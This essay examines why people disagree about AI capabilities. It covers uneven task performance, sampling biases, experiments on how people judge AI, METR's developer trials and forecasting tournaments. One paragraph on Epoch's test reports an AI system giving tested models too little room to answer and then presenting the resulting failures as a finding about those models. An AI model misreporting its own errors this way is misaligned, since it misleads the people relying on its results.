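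Real benchmarks test tasks, not gaps, so a benchmark that sampled tasks the way users do would measure the performance users experience rather than the average across gaps. Gans's model shows how average scores could mislead people, but it includes no data on how much they do.

In the model, a user who knows which tasks AI can do reliably will use it only for those and do the rest without it. Learning this takes a long time when tasks differ in many ways. Experienced users may therefore see fewer failures partly because they no longer ask for things that would fail. This could be one reason Anthropic found that longer-standing users of Claude got successful responses more often. A newcomer who asks for everything may see a more representative sample of AI performance than an expert does.

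### What the tests showed in 2026

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, the test mentioned earlier that uses game-like puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and switching to a setup adapted to OpenAI's models raised its score to 100%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

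In October, the research organisation Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee. But Epoch would not have accepted any piece of the work from a person without changes. From the same results, one person could conclude that AI does two-thirds of the job and another that it does none of it.

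The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

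Epoch's result and the Remote Labor Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, do not show that research work is much harder for AI than freelance work. Epoch used only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and an AI that succeeded at 21% of such tasks would fail all 11 about 7% of the time. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and then gave part of that work to AI. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, it will keep showing failure however much AI improves.

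Even which system is best depends on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 for mathematics, a record on Epoch's scale, but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. If a mathematician and a programmer each recommended the best model they had tried, they could easily recommend different ones.

### How quickly a sample goes out of date

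The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 39 points in 13 months, or 3 points a month. At that rate, someone who last looked at AI's freelance work eleven months ago would be wrong by about as much as the 32 points that separated the technical and the everyday observer. On ARC-AGI-3, someone would be that far off after less than four months, even using Astra's lower score on the standard setup.

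AI progress is uneven over time. In Anthropic's comparison, its own Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, so about half of the year's progress came with one model. Someone who had carefully tested either of those systems in early November would have been 20 points behind by the middle of the month. At this speed, when a person tests AI may matter as much as which tasks they test it on.

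People won't notice these jumps in every kind of task. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for a "thousand household uses". This is one writer's impression, though it fits the earlier example of the sceptic who subscribes to the newest system and asks it only for recipes and emails.

A household user might see little change for two reasons. The new AI model may still fail at the same everyday tasks, as in the model of the two observers, or the old one may already have done them well enough. In the second case, the user may be as satisfied with AI as anyone but doubt that it is still improving, so a survey only about how good AI is would not detect the disagreement.

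People who can't try the newest systems depend on what others choose to show them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) recommends a demonstration of the model to sceptics, but he could not repeat it because he could not afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time. He accepted the results because he trusted Ethan Mollick, the business professor who had published them. Mollick wrote in June, in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, that many of the most impressive results would interest only small groups of his readers, so he showed them games instead of a sophisticated social science paper. Demonstrations chosen for their wide appeal may leave out the work in which AI has improved most.

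### Will the gaps fill in?

Toner argued in October 2025 that AI would keep getting better and keep failing in important and confusing ways. She noted that models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level questions had trouble saying whether two lines crossed once or twice. Google's Gemini, while running an online shop, had reported technical bugs when it was mostly clicking in the wrong place. She did not think these particular failures would last, but she expected abilities to arrive at very different times and thought the order would matter.

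The opposing view is that once AI can do AI research, it will work out how to do whatever it is still bad at. Toner accepted that this view might be right. Anthropic argues more modestly that AI could acquire "research taste", the judgement of which problems are worth working on. It points out that AI once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles but later became good at both, and suggests that taste could improve in the same way.

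By November 2026, many of the simple failures had gone. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. He thinks the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

For example, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it enjoyable. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't identified any of them itself. Mollick was not sure whether the problems came from the model's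 taste or his own instructions.

Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also told Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects were being planned. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the newsletter. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his students had produced the plan. But he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, because he worried that it would take customers' money without giving them enough in return.

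Both sides can find support in this. The gaps people could point to in 2025 have mostly closed, and faster than many expected. The remaining gaps are largely the ones Toner's first reason predicts, since no program can grade whether a poetry course is enjoyable, and a business takes months to succeed or fail. Mollick's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and dealing with people, two other areas where Toner expected AI to lag. A year is too short to tell whether AI will improve at taste and judgement as it did at jokes and riddles.

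If AI performance evens out across tasks, people who use AI for different tasks should see more similar results and disagree less about what it can do. If it doesn't, people may find it harder to agree even when they see the same work. Anyone can see that a chatbot has miscounted how many times two lines cross, but only a reader who knows Auden's essays will notice that an interpretation ignores them. An Auden scholar could therefore see a failure in an AI-made website where a casual reader would see none.

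## Whether beliefs follow the tasks people see

AI's uneven performance can cause disagreement only if people judge AI by what they have seen it do and don't allow for what they haven't seen. Psychologists were studying both habits long before chatbots existed.

### Sound reasoning from a poor sample

People can't directly observe most of the things they judge. A teacher, for example, sees a pupil's answers but not the pupil's ability. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) that people therefore rely on samples drawn from the world or their own memory. These samples contain too much of whatever is nearby, striking or already on people's minds. Fiedler thinks people can't notice how their sample came about and correct for it, so biased samples lead to biased judgements.

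On this view, people can reason well and still be wrong. *Information Sampling and Adaptive Cognition*, edited by Fiedler and Peter Juslin, suggests starting by assuming that people mostly process their information correctly, and looking for the fault in the information itself. In *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell extend this to professionals, such as a judge deciding on guilt or a health expert estimating a risk.

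The technical observer and the everyday observer both make this mistake when they treat their own tasks as typical. But a general theory of judgement can't show how often people make it about AI, or how large the error is.

### How a bad start can last

People also decide what to try again, repeating what worked and dropping what didn't. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described a resulting "hot stove effect", named after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. People who at first overrate something keep using it and find out, but those who underrate it stop, so nothing corrects their low opinion. Denrell and March concluded that this makes learners too wary of anything new or risky.

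Suppose 1,000 people each try an AI system on three tasks. The system succeeds at 70% of such tasks, and anyone who sees fewer than two successes stops using AI. About 216 people will stop. If everyone started with a flat prior, those 216 now estimate the success rate at 20% or 40%. The other 784 estimate it at 60% or 80% and keep going, and after 100 tasks most of their estimates are close to 70%. If next year's system succeeds at 90% of the tasks, only the people who kept going will notice.

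All 1,000 people used the same system for the same kind of task, and the 216 were just unlucky. So chance differences in people's samples can cause lasting disagreement, even among people who do the same job.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who use something less after a poor start but don't give it up completely. They collect fewer results, so they correct a low opinion more slowly than a high one.

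Many people who avoid chatbots seem likely to keep avoiding them. The Pew survey found that 51% of US adults used no chatbot, and its full report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), gives their reasons. Six in ten non-users said lack of interest was a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to try a chatbot in the following year, and only 5% thought it highly likely. But Pew offered five possible reasons, and a disappointing first attempt wasn't among them, so the survey doesn't show how many non-users had tried a chatbot and been disappointed, or how many had never tried one.

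### Experiments on people judging AI

The best evidence that people's opinions of AI follow what they see it do comes from experiments in which researchers chose what participants saw. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied how people learn from AI's successes and failures. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and it did no worse on the problems that people found hard.

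Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 participants how likely ChatGPT was to solve a problem, showed them how it had done on a different one, and asked again. Participants lowered their estimates most when it had failed at a problem that was easy for people, and raised them most when it had solved one that was hard for people. This would be a sensible way to judge another person, but it worked poorly for ChatGPT because its results were unrelated to how hard people found the problem.

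They found much the same outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. About 900 current and expectant parents read real conversations in which Dewey had misinterpreted the question and given a useless answer. One group saw understandable mistakes, like explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other group saw stranger mistakes, like answering the same question by recommending baby food.

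Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless, but the strange answers reduced participants' belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the participants who had seen strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Dreyfuss and Raux assigned participants to the groups at random, so the examples must have caused these differences.

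This matters for what people hear about AI as well as what they try. People pass on strange mistakes, such as a chatbot telling a man to walk to the repair shop without his car. Two people who hear of the same number of failures could therefore form quite different opinions, depending on how strange the failures are. People may even hold mistakes against the better performer. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became especially averse to an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

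Longer experience does not always teach people which tasks to give an AI. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants made 60 choices about whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether the one they chose had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box".

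The participants who chose AI for everything had apparently seen that AI was much better than people at the hard problems and concluded that it must be better at the easy ones too. The programmer who judges AI's editing by its coding makes the same inference. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that participants expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

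People don't generalise from everything, though. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed participants how an AI system had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how it would answer another. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's view. A person may take a good answer in physics as a sign that the system can do elementary mathematics, but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature.

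This counts against the sampling explanation, because a programmer who draws no conclusion about AI's editing has little reason to argue with an editor about it. But one answer is weak evidence, and a programmer who has watched AI succeed hundreds of times may generalise more confidently than someone who has seen one success. Vafa and colleagues also found that short interactions made people overconfident about the largest models, which led them to use these models for the wrong questions when mistakes had serious consequences.

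The finding about easy failures has not held in every study. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports an experiment in which an AI drew diagrams for 577 people, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easier diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on harder ones. The evidence is good that people respond to how often they see AI fail, but mixed on whether the type of failure matters.

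### Developers who thought they were faster

In all these experiments, people could see whether the AI had succeeded. It is much harder to see whether AI has saved time, because people rarely do the same task both with and without it.

METR's trial of early 2025 is the best-known example. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7, among the best models at the time.

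The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer on average when the developers were allowed to use AI. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with those in economics predicting a 39% time saving and those in machine learning 38%.

The developers' predicted times for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell which tasks would take longer. But they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some said the work took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for speed.

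Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general. These developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help. The confidence interval for the slowdown was also wide, from 2% to 39%. METR explained that it considered the misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown, because even a 2% slowdown was far from what the developers believed.

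The result is a problem for the sampling explanation and for Fiedler's idea that people mostly read their samples correctly. The developers had done the tasks themselves, yet their estimate barely changed after months of experience. They had little to compare, though, because each finished, on average, between eight and nine tasks with AI and about seven without it, and all of these tasks were different. Counting successes doesn't require a comparison, so the trial casts more doubt on what people say about AI's effect on their productivity than on what they say about the tasks it can do.

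More recent research suggests that using AI can make this kind of judgement worse. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 people and 24 short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted that using a chatbot would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved another group only 7.5 seconds. On the easier tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with the chatbot, largely because typing or pasting the request took so long.

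In the last study, Yu and colleagues randomly chose which participants would do their first two tasks with AI. These participants later used AI for 44.5% of a set of easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it. Starting with AI also made their beliefs less accurate, because they became more inclined to think that AI was the faster way to do the easy tasks.

In Denrell and March's account of the hot stove effect, learners eventually correct an opinion that is too high because they keep trying the thing and seeing how it turns out. But someone who can't see how much time AI saves may keep an inflated opinion for as long as they use it. A sceptic who stopped using AI and an enthusiast who kept using it could then both be wrong for years.

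### The tasks developers held back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer AI. Ten came from the first trial and 47 were new, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
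| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that developers finished faster with AI, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread. The estimate for the original developers went from 19% slower to 18% faster, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as "essentially unchanged". Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI made no difference.

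METR has very little confidence in these numbers because developers had begun to keep their best uses of AI out of the trial. A developer who submitted a task had a 50% chance of having to do it without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held some tasks back for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to that.

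Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI saves eight hours on each of four tasks and nothing on the other six, so it saves 32 hours out of 100, or 32%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the trial covers only seven tasks, and AI saves eight of their 70 hours, or about 11%. Even with every measurement correct, the trial's result would be about a third of the true figure.

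METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate how much AI helped. It's hard to say by how much, because developers held back tasks based on how much they expected AI to help, and the first trial had shown how unreliable such expectations could be. Developers had again predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, which allows a partial check. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that tasks took 12% less time with AI if the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% less otherwise. The developers' expectations seem to have been partly right, though TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and preferred one that gave a larger difference.

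TFD also includes a rough, deliberately generous estimate that allows for the missing data. It assumes that developers held back half of the tasks and that these resembled the tasks on which AI had helped most. Under these assumptions, the estimated speedup rises from 6% to about 20%. The actual results for the missing tasks can't be calculated, because developers never submitted them.

The trial also shows that beliefs can determine which tasks are sampled. Developers left out some tasks because they thought AI would be very useful for them, so the trial has no results for those tasks. Someone who has heard only about the 4% speedup doesn't know about this omission.

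### Can people correct for what they know?

METR later asked 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, how much AI helped them. It asked about speed and value separately, because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an afternoon. The display would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it may not matter much to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median answers about value were between 1.4 and 2 times as much.

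METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests four possible reasons. Its staff know that the developers' beliefs differed from what the trial measured, so they may have lowered their answers towards the truth, or lowered them too far. They may do different tasks from other respondents, which would fit the sampling explanation. Or they may find it harder to switch to the kinds of work that AI does best.

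METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which is plausible because its staff had read, and in some cases written, the best evidence that people overestimate what AI does for them. If they lowered their answers because of that evidence, people can correct for a misleading impression once they know about it. But their lower answers weren't necessarily more accurate, and nobody measured how much value AI added for METR's staff or anyone else in the survey.

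METR's staff may also look sceptical because of who answered the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR approached by email took part, while the response rate among its staff and their contacts was much higher. If enthusiasts are more willing to fill in a long survey about AI, the outside groups would contain too many of them, and METR's staff could look sceptical even if their views were typical. The survey asked respondents how they divided their working time, so METR could at least compare its staff with outsiders who do similar work. To test whether knowing about the 2025 trial affects people's answers, METR could tell a random half of the respondents about it before asking them anything.

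Some evidence suggests that the high answers were inflated. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had said at least twice that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could examine public results from only two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

METR's impression is that many people took its first estimates of time horizons to apply to all tasks, although the paper explained at length that they covered only software tasks that a computer can score. METR has not measured this, but the misreading suggests that people sometimes treat a sample as typical even when they have been told that it isn't.

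### Which comes first, use or belief?

In non-experimental data, people who use AI more tend to rate it more highly. METR found that heavier and more experienced users reported larger gains, and Lazer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey. Under the sampling explanation, this pattern is a sign that use shapes belief. But belief may shape use, or something else, such as occupation, may shape both.

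Suppose 50 of 100 workers think highly of AI before they try it. Of those 50, 40 become heavy users, and so do 10 of the other 50. In a survey, 80% of heavy users will then say they think highly of AI, compared with 20% of light users, even though using it hasn't changed anyone's mind.

Occupation could also produce a large gap on its own. Suppose 50 of the workers are programmers and 50 are builders. 80% of programmers use AI heavily and 80% think highly of it, while both figures are 20% for builders. Within each occupation, heavy users are no more likely than light users to think highly of AI. But across both occupations, 34 of the 50 heavy users (68%) think highly of it, compared with 32% of the light users. A survey that compared workers only within the same occupation would find no gap.

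Comparing people in the same occupation can remove the effect of occupation, but it can't show whether use or belief came first. METR's survey only roughly controls for occupation. Everyone in it did technical work, and heavier users still reported larger gains, but the respondents included engineers, academics and company founders, whose work differs a good deal.

Education is another possible common cause, since NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that AI use rises with education level. People in different jobs also have different things at stake. The Next Web (2026) reports that 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. The experts have certainly seen more of AI, but they also chose careers in it.

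Large polls are of limited help here because most of their questions are about whether people welcome AI rather than how capable they think it is. In the Pew survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. This doesn't show that young people think AI is weak, since someone who expects it to take their first job may think it is very capable. The survey also found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, but that answer combines a view of how fast AI is advancing with a view of whether that speed is good.

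In a May 2024 survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public when an AI system would first have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. The median respondent in each group thought there was a 50% chance by 2050. The researchers must have seen far more of AI than the public, but the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly. However, watching AI do tasks can't settle whether it feels anything, so exposure may make more difference to people's forecasts of what AI can do.

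The experiments show that people's experience with AI can change their opinion of it, and that their opinion can change how much they use it. Strange mistakes lowered parents' opinion of Dewey and then made them less likely to use it. Yu and colleagues found that using AI raised people's opinion of its speed and led them to use it more. If a small early difference can grow like this, enthusiasts surveyed years later will have a great deal of experience with AI and sceptics will have very little, and there may be no single answer to whether the opinion or the experience came first.

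No study seems to have isolated the effect that matters most for disputes among informed people. The experiments that assigned examples at random were mostly brief and measured participants' opinions of one chatbot or one kind of task. The surveys covered people's real work, but researchers had no control over it. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned experienced users different kinds of work to do with AI for several weeks, then asked them how capable it is overall or how fast it is improving.

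## What forecasting tournaments show

A forecasting tournament asks everyone to judge the same tasks. Participants give probabilities for precisely worded events, such as AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain year, and the organisers later check what happened. If two people disagree about that question, it can't be because one is thinking of programming and the other of editing. But the tournament can't control what they have already seen AI do, and they may still disagree because of that. Someone who has watched AI solve contest problems all year has better evidence about the Olympiad than someone who has only watched it write emails.

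### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. Ezra Karger, who led the research, explained its purpose in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who debate policy often assume these risks are big enough to matter but rarely state the belief they start from.

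The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams, and later the experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says the organisers gave prizes for good written explanations. On questions about years after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast, because they could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy.

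| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe from any cause kills over 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI causes such a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year | 2.75% | 19% |

The experts in the two AI rows are AI specialists, and those in the last row are experts of all kinds. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) that few people changed their minds during the four months, even among the most active participants and despite the money on offer.

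This seems to count against the sampling explanation, which predicts that people's views should move closer once each has seen what the other saw. But the participants exchanged arguments rather than experiences, and they stopped forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The format may also have kept their views from converging. In comments on the announcement, one participant doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex topics. Another reported often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by then. A third commenter said that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The institute later brought 22 people together for a more intensive exchange, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

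Other results more clearly suggest that participants disagreed because they started with different beliefs. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Watching AI do tasks would have taught them little about nuclear war, so they probably differed in how dangerous they thought the world was in general.

The participants who were most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If they had disagreed about extinction because they had seen AI do different tasks, they should have disagreed about AI's near future too. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated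 how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. This differs from having an unusual prior, because a rational person with one would still give contrary evidence its full weight.

### If AGI arrives anyway

After the tournament, the organisers surveyed the participants again and asked for forecasts that assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, superforecasters gave a median probability of 1% for human extinction by 2100, up from their earlier figure of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The AI specialists went from 2% to 6%.

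Without this assumption, the specialists' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters'. With it, their estimate was still six times as high, and the gap grew from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points. Disagreement about whether AGI would arrive therefore explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it comes from disagreement about what would happen after AGI arrived, which supports the idea that people differ over AI's consequences. However, only 23 AI specialists answered, and the wording about extinction differed slightly between the two surveys.

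The gap over economic growth is less reliable than it looks in the table. Hadshar reports that when more people answered the same question in the later survey, the experts' median fell to 10% and the AI specialists' median was 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. But in the same survey, the AI specialists' median was 15% for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which was defined as this same kind of growth. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, the date in the growth question, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. They may have thought about AI when answering one question and about the history of economic growth when answering the other.

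The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on how AGI was defined. During the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI existed. In the later survey, they gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply, or transform the economy as profoundly, by 2070. The difference between these two forecasts is about as large as the difference between the superforecasters and the AI specialists on the second question, to which the specialists answered 20%.

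Both groups also forecast when someone would publicly demonstrate an AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions from many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game quickly. The superforecasters' median was 2060, though they considered anything from 2035 to 2120 plausible, and the experts' median was 2046. One team wrote that its members differed mainly in whether they extended very recent trends or took a "long view" of some 75 years of AI, with its many failed predictions. They could have known about both the recent trends and the longer history and disagreed about which mattered more.

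### Who was right about AI

By mid-2025, the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In September they published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI specialists |
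|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the other forecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to a single result, which would favour that view by a factor of only two to four.

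The sampling explanation seems to fit this well, since AI specialists had seen more of AI and so were less surprised by what it did. But perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and in AI they happened to be right. Climate experts also expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, and there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50. Machines took 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the climate experts 600,000.

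Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The organisers note that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

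Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risk, including the risk from AI. This favours starting beliefs or expected consequences over the sampling explanation, because participants who knew more about recent progress did not lean towards any particular view of the risk. It is also a reason to doubt that near-term results alone will settle the dispute.

### Do different professions expect different things?

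If people's jobs determine what they see AI do, and what they see determines their forecasts, computer scientists and economists should make different forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel that began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

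In the first three rounds, or waves, the four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. The organisers made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, when chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against a simple link between occupation and belief. Experts' forecasts could still depend on which tasks they have seen AI do, if that varies more within professions than between them. For example, one economist may program with agents every day while a colleague has only tried a chatbot.

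The differences between professions may also have disappeared because the questions named the tasks. Anthropic's survey of Claude users found differences between occupations in people's answers about their own work. But the panel's first waves also included broad questions, such as how AI's impact will compare with that of earlier technologies, so specific wording is unlikely to be the whole reason.

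Individual experts disagreed a great deal. A quarter of the panel's experts thought that by 2040 most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. In the survey of economists, disagreement accounted for only about 16% of the variation in growth forecasts.

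They were as divided about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems had been solved when the panel answered. A quarter of the experts thought the chance was above 81%, and another quarter thought it was below 30%. Williams reports that in 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The most confident quarter had thought this outcome at least 2.7 times as likely as the most doubtful quarter had. The proof gives anyone who was undecided between the two groups some reason to favor the confident one on mathematics, though not necessarily on drugs.

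### Same words, different questions

The panel also forecast whether AI progress up to 2030 would best match a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. The blogger titotal pointed out that the question was actually what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The expert should then expect about 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" on average (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). So an expert who answered 36% and one who ignored the panel and answered 23% could have the same view of AI.

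Two experts could also have different reasons for predicting that half the panel will choose "rapid". One may think rapid progress has a 50% chance, while the other may expect the panel to split evenly whatever happens. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal argues that many others probably did too, since it came with more than three pages of text.

The institute corrected its wording. Karger defended the design, saying that researchers can score a forecast of the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast progress has been. He also said the report's main findings did not depend on this question. That seems right, but the 23% isn't safe evidence of what experts believe about AI. Tournaments are useful here because everyone answers the same question, but it is unclear whether everyone did in this case.

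### What changed by 2026

In April and May 2026, the panel repeated its forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver on which credit cards, a "technology of the decade", score 7, electricity scores 8 and agriculture scores 9. Forecasting Research Institute compared the new answers with those from the summer of 2025:

| Average expected impact | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
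|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
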